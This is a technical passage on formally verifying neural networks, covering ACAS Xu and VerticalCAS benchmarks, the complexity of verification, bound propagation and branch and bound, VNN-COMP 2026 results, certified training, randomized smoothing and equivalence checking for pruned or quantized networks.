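ACAS Xu is still a benchmark in the annual verification competition, though no longer a hard one. The organisers check the first four rules on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools completed all the checks in 2026, and that they proved the rule in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47. The 186 include the five checks on which Reluplex ran out of time.

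The whole benchmark now runs within six hours, compared with ten days for a slightly smaller set in 2017. Faster hardware accounts for part of the difference, since the three tools ran on machines with graphics processors. The methods have also changed. The best tools combine bound propagation with branch and bound, which replaces much of the simplex work with faster calculations that can run in parallel.

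SuperSimple, one of the less successful entries, is a deliberately basic tool. It first searches for a counterexample and then tries to prove the rule by bound propagation, without splitting. It settled 92 of the 186 checks, so about half of them can be settled without a more elaborate method.

SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the promising ones for the most extreme outputs, and reports that a rule holds if none of these outputs breaks it. It never computes a guaranteed bound. On ACAS Xu it gave 157 answers, including 115 that a rule held, and the organisers recorded no errors. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a good search finds most violations. However, SobolBox gave two wrong answers on a benchmark of image-generating networks, which also have only five effective inputs, so its record on ACAS Xu cannot replace a proof.

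### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so it could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. For the rule that took 110 hours, Reluplex made only about 37,000 splits per network, so it never had to consider most of the cases individually. Complexity theory explains why no known method can guarantee such a large reduction for every network.

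Finding a counterexample is NP-complete because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. The standard puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can test this clause:

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

It outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. The sum over all clauses is therefore zero exactly when the choice solves the puzzle. Since a network accepts values between 0 and 1 as well, a second output adds up the following term for each variable:

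x − ReLU(2x − 1)

This is zero only at 0 and 1, so an input that makes both outputs zero is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm can do. The competition includes 100 networks built from puzzles in this way, and half of the puzzles are solvable. The organisers know the answers in advance, so they can use these networks to find errors in the tools.

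Proving that a rule holds means showing that no counterexample exists. Deciding whether this is true is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in a class called coNP. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but if NP and coNP are different classes, as most theorists believe, some true rules have no proof that is both short and easy to check. A proof for a particular network may still be short, and Ladner and colleagues list checkable proofs from competing tools as a long-term goal. For now, the 139 proved results on ACAS Xu depend on the correctness of the tools.

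Comparing two networks is just as hard in this sense. If one of them always outputs zero, ε-equivalence means that the other's outputs always stay between −ε and ε, so checking it amounts to verifying a single network. Earlier researchers had shown that proving ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for top-1 equivalence in 2024. Because two classes can tie for the highest score, they first had to show that verifying a single network remains hard when every condition is a strict inequality. They then turned that problem into a comparison of labels.

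ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, but that is not few enough to escape these results in practice. If a network has d inputs, ℓ layers including the output layer, and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, its input space divides into at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, in each of which the network computes a single affine map. For an ACAS Xu network this bound is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, which is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still far too many regions to list.

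Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, asked whether an algorithm could run in time equal to some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the network's size. They showed that no such algorithm exists under standard assumptions, even for networks with a single hidden layer. If 3-SAT requires exponential time, then for a fixed number of layers the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d, so listing the regions is essentially the best possible general method. Depth is a separate source of difficulty, because even with a single input, deciding whether a network ever produces a positive output is NP-hard if the number of layers is unlimited.

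Froese and colleagues proved that even approximating a network's maximum output to within a constant factor is NP-hard. Therefore, no fast bound propagation method can give reasonably tight bounds for every network unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm.

These theorems concern the hardest networks of a given size, and networks trained to advise aircraft are usually not built to encode logic puzzles. The theorems do not predict how long a verifier will take on a particular network, and the progress on ACAS Xu since 2017 does not contradict them. Under the stated assumptions, they imply that no verifier is fast on every network, so a verifier's success on some networks is weak evidence that it will succeed on others of the same size.

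Two networks that compute the same function can also differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a program used to create another of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it has more unstable neurons but still computes the same function. The networks it rewrites include ACAS Xu networks, and the same rules are harder to prove for the rewritten versions.

### From single decisions to whole encounters

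All ten rules concern a single decision by a single network, but avoiding a collision takes a series of decisions. A system could alternate every second between "weak left" and "weak right" while an intruder approaches from directly ahead. It would satisfy the rule against advising "clear of conflict", but the aircraft would continue almost straight towards the intruder. ACAS Xu also uses each piece of advice to select which of its 45 networks to use next, and a proof about one network does not cover this switching.

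Closed-loop verification includes the motion of the aircraft. A tool starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, bounds the advice the network can give for them, calculates where the aircraft could be at the next step, and repeats from there. The result is a proof if none of the computed sets touches the forbidden region.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 closed-loop problems. One of the problems is VerticalCAS, which is related to ACAS Xu and advises pilots to climb or descend. It consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advice, each with three inputs and 100 ReLUs.

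At the start, the intruder is between 129 and 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The two will lose horizontal separation in 25 seconds. The networks give new advice every second, and the pilot responds with one of several permitted accelerations. The rule is that the vertical distance must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten steps.

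The benchmark requires this for every sequence of permitted accelerations. Since that is difficult for some tools, the organisers also allow two simplified versions. In one, the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and in the other, the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. Two tools analysed both versions and agreed on all the results, and a third confirmed those for the middle acceleration.

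| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | violated | violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | violated | violated |

No run took longer than half a second. However, the proofs cover only the two fixed ways of choosing an acceleration, not a pilot who varies the response from one second to the next.

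The violations at the two fastest descents are not evidence against the networks, because no advice could have satisfied the rule from those starting points. The benchmark allows a maximum upward acceleration of a third of gravity, or about 10.7 feet per second squared. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 28.5 feet per second, and immediately accelerates upward at this maximum. By the benchmark's equations, it is 105.9 feet above the intruder after one second and 93.5 feet after two. If it starts out descending at 25.5 feet per second, it is 99.5 feet above the intruder after two seconds.

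At 22.5 feet per second, the strongest response keeps the distance above 105 feet. Here the outcome does depend on the advice and on how the pilot follows it. The benchmark defines a near collision as less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation. A violation of the rule is not a near collision, because the rule checks only the vertical distance and at least 15 seconds remain before the aircraft lose their horizontal separation.

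Closed-loop results depend heavily on how the loop is modeled, as another problem shows. A network has to bring a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools proved that it does so if the system runs the network every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, which assumes that the network runs continuously, found a violation.

Closed-loop tools also lose precision over time, because each step adds approximation error and the next step starts from the enlarged set. In a 40-second spacecraft docking problem, simulations look safe, but one tool's computed sets grow until they are useless. Another tool can prove safety only after halving the range of initial speeds. No tool has solved the full problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this mainly to the problem's nonlinear safety condition.

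Tools can reduce the error by dividing the starting set into smaller pieces, but the number of pieces grows quickly. For a drone with 12 state variables, one tool used 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, while another solved the same problem in 33 seconds.

Progress from 2025 to 2026 was modest, and the set of solved problems hardly changed. One of the four tools, JuliaReach, ran much faster on several problems after its developers reworked its code, while the other three took about as long as before. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and all are far smaller than the largest networks that tools can verify in isolation. In the easiest case, a cruise control network must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. Each of the four tools took a few seconds or less to prove that it does.

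The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. In one problem, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, and the organisers supply two networks of the same size. One was trained on individual states and the other on sets of nearby states. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to prove the first network safe and 2.3 seconds to prove the second safe.

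## Image classifiers: proving local robustness

Engineers could write rules for the advice of an ACAS Xu network, which has only five inputs. There are no comparable rules for classifying a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, so researchers usually prove local robustness around labelled test images. The radius r normally limits the change to each pixel value separately, so r = 8/255 allows every value to rise or fall by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale.

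To prove local robustness when class j is correct, a verifier computes a lower bound on the score difference fⱼ(x) − fᵢ(x) over the whole region for every other class i. The network is locally robust if all these bounds are positive. With 100 classes there are 99 bounds, and the proof fails if even one is too loose to be positive.

### Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

Most tools compute such bounds by bound propagation, of which there are three main grades. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to compare them:

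y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1.

Athavale and colleagues use this network as their running example. Its largest output is 2, which it reaches whenever x₁ is 1. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 2.2.

Interval arithmetic, which tracks only the range of each number, puts x₁ + x₂ between 0 and 2 and x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 1. The first ReLU leaves its range unchanged and the second cuts its range to 0 to 1, so y lies between 0 and 3. The upper bound is too high because the two neurons share inputs, but interval arithmetic treats their ranges as independent.

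The resulting error grows quickly with depth. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between −1 and 1, one layer computes their sum and difference, and the next layer does the same to the results. The outputs are then 2x₁ and 2x₂, which lie between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4. After ten such pairs of layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

A zonotope avoids this by writing every number as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, each of which can vary between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5e₂. Sums and differences keep this form exactly:

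x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂
x₁ − x₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂

The first expression is never negative, so its ReLU passes it on unchanged. The second can have either sign, which makes its neuron unstable. A ReLU bends at zero, and no expression of this form can follow the bend, so the tool encloses it in a straight band. If b lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(b) lies between b/2 and b/2 + 0.5. The tool therefore replaces ReLU(b) by b/2 + 0.25 + 0.25e₃, where the new variable e₃ gives the position within the band. Adding the two neurons gives

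y = 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃.

The maximum is 2.5, when all three variables are 1. The result depends on how tightly the band fits. Athavale and colleagues use a band twice as wide in their example and get a bound of 3, which is no better than intervals give.

Linear bounds, the approach of a 2018 method called CROWN, enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines that need not be parallel. The tool starts at the output and substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. In the example, the upper line for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and therefore

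y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5.

The upper bound here is the same as with the zonotope. The advantage is that the lower line can be any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1. The best slope depends on what later layers do with the neuron. For example, the output ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁/2 + x₂/2 equals half the distance between x₁ and x₂, so it is never negative. A slope of 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.5, but a slope of 1/2 gives exactly 0. An improved version of CROWN adjusts the slopes, called α, step by step with the same kind of optimisation that trains networks.

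Tighter bounds take more computation. Interval bounds take about as much as running the network twice. A zonotope gains a variable for every unstable neuron, and linear bounds require a separate backward calculation for each neuron whose range the tool needs.

### Branch and bound

None of the three methods can prove that y stays below 2.2, because their bounds are 2.5 or 3. The remaining error comes from the one unstable neuron, so the tool splits the problem into two cases by the sign of that neuron's input, x₁ − x₂. If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, the ReLU passes it on and y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, the ReLU outputs 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. The two cases cover all inputs, so y stays below 2.2.

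Branch and bound repeats this step. The tool sets aside the pieces that its bounds prove robust and splits the rest again, until it has proved every piece robust or found a counterexample. Since each split can double the number of pieces, it is important to split the neurons that tighten the bounds most.

A tool can also split the range of an input, which works well for ACAS Xu. But in an image with 3,072 pixel values, halving the range of one value hardly changes the region, and halving the range of all of them would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Tools such as PyRAT therefore split neurons for larger image networks.

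Splitting a neuron also adds a constraint on the inputs, and α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier in recent competitions, uses this constraint without calling a slower solver. Suppose that in the branch where x₁ ≤ x₂ the tool has to bound 2x₁ − x₂ from above. Over the whole square the maximum is 2, at (1, 0), but that point lies outside the branch. Inside the branch, x₂ − x₁ is never negative, so adding β(x₂ − x₁) for any β ≥ 0 can only raise the expression, and the maximum of the new expression is still a valid bound:

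2x₁ − x₂ + β(x₂ − x₁) = (2 − β)x₁ + (β − 1)x₂.

With β = 1 this equals x₁, so the bound falls from 2 to 1, the true maximum in this branch. The tool optimises β in the same way as the slopes α, and its name comes from the two letters.

All of this is matrix arithmetic, so a graphics processor can handle many pieces at once. The tool also adds cutting planes, which are linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron states. For small networks, it can pass the problem and the tight bounds it has already computed to a commercial optimiser.

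### The 2026 competition

In VNN-COMP 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues ran all the tools on cloud machines that cost the same to rent. The organisers gave no bonus for speed, and they rescaled the points for each benchmark so that the best tool received 100. A benchmark with 12 instances therefore counted as much as one with 1,080.

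α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. Vibecheck, a new tool that an AI coding assistant largely wrote, came second with 2,279, followed by PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. The fifth tool, NNV, had less than half the winner's score. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, the basic tool that never splits, produced 544 proofs with linear bounds alone and without a graphics processor.

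The overall score combines very different tasks, so the individual benchmarks are more informative about image classifiers. The table gives the best tool's result on five of them.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Radius | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cifar100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | not stated | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| tinyimagenet (200 classes) | 3.6 million | not stated | 139 | 39 | 22 |
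| VGG16 (large photographs) | 138 million | not stated | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Certified training (small photographs) | not stated | 1/255 to 8/255 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 1 to 15 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

α,β-CROWN led on all five benchmarks except tinyimagenet, where Vibecheck settled one more instance. The best tools settled 80% of the instances in cifar100, 89% in tinyimagenet and all of them in VGG16.

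Either a proof or a counterexample settles an instance, so these percentages do not measure robustness. The first two benchmarks also exclude every image that plain CROWN can verify. SuperSimple proved none of the remaining cifar100 instances, so the 127 proofs came from stronger bounds and splitting. Ladner and colleagues give no radius for the first three benchmarks, so proofs on them cannot be compared with the changes an image might undergo.

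The difficulty of verification depends more on how many neurons are unstable within the region than on how many parameters the network has. The VGG16 result may therefore be less impressive than the network's size suggests, even though it has about 40 times as many parameters as the others. Its 18 specifications range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, and a change to one pixel leaves most neurons stable even in a huge network. The time limit for VGG16 also averages 20 minutes, compared with 100 seconds for the two smaller benchmarks.

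The traffic sign networks are the opposite case. Most of their weights can only be 1 or −1, which makes the networks small and fast enough for a car. The benchmark tests three images per network at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in grey levels. No tool proved any instance robust, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45.

On the cifar100 benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 129 of the 200 instances (64.5%) in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), compared with 160 in 2026. The networks and time limit appear to be the same, but the benchmark draws its images at random, so part of the improvement could come from easier images.

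NNV reported even more proofs in 2025, 190 in total, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200 instances, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs were false. NNV's entry included a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. In 2026 NNV reported 93 proofs on this benchmark.

### Training networks to be provable

Verifiers do much better on networks trained for verification. Like ordinary training, certified training rewards correct answers on the training images, but it also rewards tight bounds. For each training image, the program propagates intervals through the network and takes the worst scores they allow, meaning the lowest for the correct class and the highest for every other class. It then adjusts the weights to improve the answer these scores would give.

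Intervals overestimate the worst-case error, so a network trained only on these worst scores fails to learn fine distinctions. Training on attacked images underestimates the error, because an attack may miss the worst image in the region. The true worst-case error lies between the two estimates. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of both, and developers can tune the weight.

Konstantin Kaulen, an organiser of the competition, used MTL-IBP to train six networks for a new benchmark. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results below. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness.

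| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

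CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, on which ordinary networks reach more than 95% accuracy. Certified training at radius 8/255 therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by almost 40 percentage points, so a user who never faces an attacker would be far better off with an ordinary network. Even with certified training, the verifier can certify only about one image in three.

Kaulen calls these networks state of the art, but that is true at most for standard ReLU designs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) reported about 40% certified accuracy at 8/255 and about 55% ordinary accuracy for their network, SortNet, in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. SortNet replaces the usual weighted sums and ReLUs with operations that sort their inputs and cannot amplify a change in any pixel.

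A better verifier would hardly raise the figures at 8/255, so any large improvement has to come from training. The standard network labels 57.19% of the images correctly. The verifier certifies 35.49% of all images and leaves at most 1.34% undecided. For the remaining correctly labeled images, about 20% of the total, it found an image within the radius that the network mislabels.

The verifier matters more at 2/255, where its time limit may determine whether the wide or the standard network looks more robust. The wide network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, compared with 66.04% for the standard one. If all the undecided images turned out to be robust, the wide network would be ahead, with 74.61% to 72.62%. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 images, which took 35 days of computing in total.

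Certified accuracy also supports a statistical claim about images outside the test set. If new images come from the same source as the 10,000 test images, the probability that the network labels one correctly and robustly at 8/255 is at least about 35%, with a margin of error of one point. The proofs for the test images do not cover any particular new image. An operator would have to run the verifier again, possibly for many minutes, and would still not know whether the network's label for the unperturbed image was right.

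### Randomized smoothing

All of these methods analyze the network's weights, so they become slower and less precise as networks grow. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs, so researchers can apply it to classifiers of any size or design. Its usual form comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019).

It turns an existing classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and outputs the class that the base classifier is most likely to choose for the noisy image. If that class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within the radius

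R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.975) is 1.96. The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof considers the worst base classifier that is consistent with p. Suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance d. Among all sets of noisy images with probability p, the set that loses the most probability is the one on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Only the direction of the move matters then, and the new probability is

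Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

The winning class keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, that is, when d is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

In practice nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates it by sampling. Suppose σ is 0.25 and the base classifier labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies "cat". The observed share is 99%, but p could be slightly lower, and a standard statistical calculation gives a lower limit of 98.9% with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29, about 0.57. If an attacker moved the image by 0.25, "cat" would still have a probability of at least Φ(1.29), or 90%.

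The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. The theorem is exact, but for each image there is up to a 0.1% chance that the sampling overestimated p and the stated radius is too large.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still have adversarial examples close to the same image, so a company that deployed it alone could not rely on the certificate. In practice, the program can only estimate the smoothed classifier's predictions by sampling. If the vote among the samples is close, the program has to abstain or risk returning the wrong class.

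Sampling also takes most of the computing time. A processor that classifies 1,000 images a second needs 100 seconds to classify 100,000 noisy copies of one image. At that rate, the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, would take 58 days. Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500 validation images.

Large radii require far more copies. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take 24 million copies. Stronger noise also increases the radius, but it hides more of the image. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, ordinary accuracy was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

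At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the ImageNet images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They remove the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to reconstruct images from noisy versions, then pass the result to an ordinary classifier. Neither network needs special training.

These percentages are much higher than those for certified training, but the radii measure different things. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 input values. If an attacker spreads a Euclidean change of 0.5 evenly over them, each value moves by 0.5/√150,528, or about 0.0013, which is a third of one grey level. Brightening the whole picture by one grey level is a change of about 1.5, which is outside the certified radius. A radius of 0.5 is more useful against changes concentrated in a few pixels, because it allows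 a single value to move by half its range.

### Pixel radii and changes in use

The main objection to all these proofs is that real changes to images rarely stay within a small pixel radius. Making a photograph ten grey levels brighter already exceeds a radius of 8/255, although nobody would mistake the object. Moving the camera slightly can turn a dark pixel at an edge into a bright one. Rain, dirt and blur also change pixels by more than a small radius allows. A proof at 8/255 is therefore no evidence that a classifier will classify images correctly after any of these changes.

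Defenders can answer that a counterexample is still informative. If a change that people cannot see alters the label, the classifier has a flaw, even if that change never occurs in use. This argument justifies searching for counterexamples at small radii, but a proof at a small radius is still not good evidence of safety, because the same network can misclassify images taken in the rain.

Another reply is to verify robustness to changes that do occur, often called semantic perturbations. One way is to place an image generator in front of the classifier and verify the two as a single network. The inputs are then a few numbers that control the generator, such as how far it slants a handwritten digit. The competition includes 72 such instances, and six tools settled all of them, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. Another benchmark does the same for a network that steers an aircraft along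 a taxiway. A generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings, so the input region has four dimensions instead of thousands. Nine tools settled all 60 instances, 59 of them with proofs.

Working in fewer dimensions makes these proofs much easier, but each proof covers only images that the generator can produce. It may not apply to real slanted digits or taxiways if they look different, so somebody has to test the generator against real data.

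The MetaRoom benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes, rather than a generator, to calculate how each pixel varies as a robot's camera moves. It then gives the verifier the lowest and highest value of each pixel. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 instances, 93 of them with proofs. Camera movement is a realistic kind of change, but the movements tested so far are unrealistically small, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Larger movements are harder to verify because treating the pixels separately adds many images that no camera position could produce.

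For object detectors, the condition on the outputs can also differ. In a benchmark based on a small version of the YOLO detector, the network must keep at least one box that identifies the original object with sufficient confidence, but the other boxes may change. α,β-CROWN proved that the network meets this condition in 66 of 72 instances.

Another objection is that an expert would not count some of the counterexamples as errors, because the altered image, or even the original, could reasonably have either label. Tramèr and colleagues had shown this for large radii, at which people often changed their own labels. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often it happens at the smaller radii that verifiers usually use.

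The experiments used α,β-CROWN on three networks for handwritten digits, at radii of 0.03 and 0.05, and on three CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 0.03. Experts could not inspect thousands of images, so groups of other classifiers labeled them instead, nine classifiers for digits and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label was acceptable if at least about 30% of the group chose it, so one image could have several acceptable labels. A counterexample counted as a false alarm if the verified network gave it an acceptable label.

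By this measure, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples for digits (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 for CIFAR-10 (3.4%) were false alarms. Afzal and colleagues report 6.9% and 1.95%, which match the counts for one digit network and one CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.03. They also checked those two networks' counterexamples by hand and found more false alarms than the classifiers did. They counted 79 of 695 for digits, which is 11.4% (they report 12.86%), and 35 of 615 for CIFAR-10, which is 5.7%.

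At these radii, roughly nine in ten counterexamples are therefore real mistakes, so the objection does not account for most of the networks' failures. It would be stronger at a radius large enough to cover the changes that networks encounter in use.

Afzal and colleagues propose a specification that permits any label the group of classifiers accepts for the original image. If an image could be a 4 or a 9, the network may answer either, but 8 is a violation. With this change, the number of proofs for the digit networks rose from 1,572 to 1,682. In a manual check of one network at radius 0.03, 22 of 682 counterexamples (3.2%) were false alarms. A related specification, affinity robustness, lets an expert define groups of labels that the network is allowed to confuse.

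Both proposals rely partly on whoever supplies the labels, rather than on distance alone. If the nine classifiers share a mistake, the specification allows the tested network to make it too. The specification also allows the network to label a clear 4 as a 9 whenever three of the nine classifiers do.

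## Pruned and quantized networks: proving equivalence

A proof of local robustness or of a safety rule applies to one network with fixed weights. Engineers often change the weights before deployment because the original network is too large or too slow for the device that will run it. Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole neurons. Quantization rounds the weights to a small number of levels, so that each needs, for example, one byte instead of four. This would shrink the 45 ACAS Xu networks from 2.4 megabytes to 0.6. After such a change, the earlier tests, simulations and proofs cover only the original network, not the one that will be deployed.

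Measuring the copy's accuracy only partly solves this problem. Teuber and colleagues pruned 51% of the weights in a small network for handwritten digits and trained it further, and its accuracy fell from 96.54% to 96.45%. On 10,000 test images, that is a net loss of nine correct labels. The copy could have mislabeled 59 images that the original got right and correctly labeled 50 that the original got wrong. Its test accuracy also doesn't guarantee how it will label any particular image outside the test set.

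### Verifying again, reusing a proof or bounding the difference

One option is to verify the copy from scratch. This is quick for ACAS Xu, where the best tools in the competition check all the rules in less than six hours. But verification requires a written specification, and much of the evidence about a network may come from tests and expert reviews, which are harder to repeat than a proof.

If a proof exists for the original network, a tool can try to reuse it for the compressed one. A branch-and-bound proof divides the input region into pieces and gives each piece a bound that proves the property there. For example, the proof that y₁ never exceeds 7 in the small two-input network has two pieces, with bounds of 5 for the upper half of the input square and 7 for the lower half. If compression changes a weight used in these bounds from 3 to 2.9, the same split gives 4.9 and 6.8, so the proof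 needs no new search. If the weight becomes 3.1, the bounds are 5.1 and 7.2. The upper half is still proved, and splitting the lower half once more, at x₂ = −0.5, completes the proof.

*MUC-G4* (2025) reuses proofs for both pruned and quantized networks. It uses minimal unsatisfiable cores from the original network's proof to guide the search for a proof about the pruned or quantized network. These cores are sets of contradictory constraints that stop being contradictory if any one of them is removed. Reusing them can save time, but only for properties already proved for the original.

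Engineers can also bound the difference between the two networks' outputs, which requires neither a definition of correct behaviour nor an earlier proof. Two networks are ε-equivalent in a region if each output differs by at most ε there. If the original's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold T in that region, the copy's score stays below T + ε. Both networks choose the same label wherever the gap between the original's best and second-best scores is more than 2ε.

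### Why two separate analyses are not enough

Bounding each network's output separately and then subtracting can give loose bounds on the difference, because the calculation ignores that both networks receive the same input. In the earlier example, the original computes ReLU(x) and the copy computes ReLU(0.9x), with x between −1 and 1. Subtraction gives a range of −0.9 to 1 because it allows the original to receive x = 1 while the copy receives x = −1. The true difference lies between 0 and 0.1.

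We now add a second layer that multiplies the result by 2 in the original and by 1.9 in the copy. The table compares the bounds from several methods.

| Method | Difference after layer 1 | Difference after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges | −0.9 to 1 | −1.71 to 2 |
| Separate zonotopes | −0.5 to 0.55 | −1 to 1.145 |
| Tracked difference, using ranges | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.29 |
| True difference | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.29 |

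Zonotopes help somewhat because they express both outputs in terms of the same input x. The original's output becomes 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁ and the copy's becomes 0.45x + 0.225 + 0.225e₂, where e₁ and e₂ stand for the approximation errors and vary between −1 and 1. When we subtract, most of the x terms cancel, but the errors do not, because the tool treats e₁ and e₂ as independent. Together they contribute up to 0.475 in either direction.

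Tracking the difference directly avoids most of this error. Before the ReLUs, the difference is x − 0.9x = 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A ReLU cannot increase the distance between two numbers, so the same bounds hold afterwards.

### How a difference passes through a layer

Suppose the previous layer produced the values p in the original and q in the copy. The next layer computes u = W₁p + b₁ in the original and v = W₂q + b₂ in the copy, where the W's are weights and the b's are added constants. Adding and subtracting W₁q gives

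u − v = W₁(p − q) + (W₁ − W₂)q + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term is the existing difference, multiplied by the original's weights. The other two are new differences that arise because the layers differ. In the example, the second layer multiplies the existing difference by 2, which gives −0.2 to 0.2. It then adds 0.1 times the copy's value. That product is between 0 and 0.09, so the total is the −0.2 to 0.29 in the table.

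The rule also explains why a tool that tracks differences can immediately show that a network agrees with an identical copy. Both networks receive the same input, so the difference starts at zero, and every term stays zero. If pruning removes a single weight w, the difference it introduces in that layer is w multiplied by one neuron's value, no matter how large the network is.

ReLUs are harder, because a neuron may be on (its input is positive throughout the region) in one network and off (its input is negative throughout) in the other. Let a be the input to a ReLU in the original and b the input to the matching ReLU in the copy.

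| Original | Copy | Difference after the ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | on | a − b |
| on | off | a |
| off | on | −b |
| unstable | off | ReLU(a) |
| off | unstable | −ReLU(b) |
| on | unstable | (a − b) − ReLU(−b) |
| unstable | on | (a − b) + ReLU(−a) |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and a − b |

The first four cases need no approximation. The next two involve a ReLU that the tool has already approximated when analyzing the single network, so it can reuse that result. Only the last three require a new approximation of the difference.

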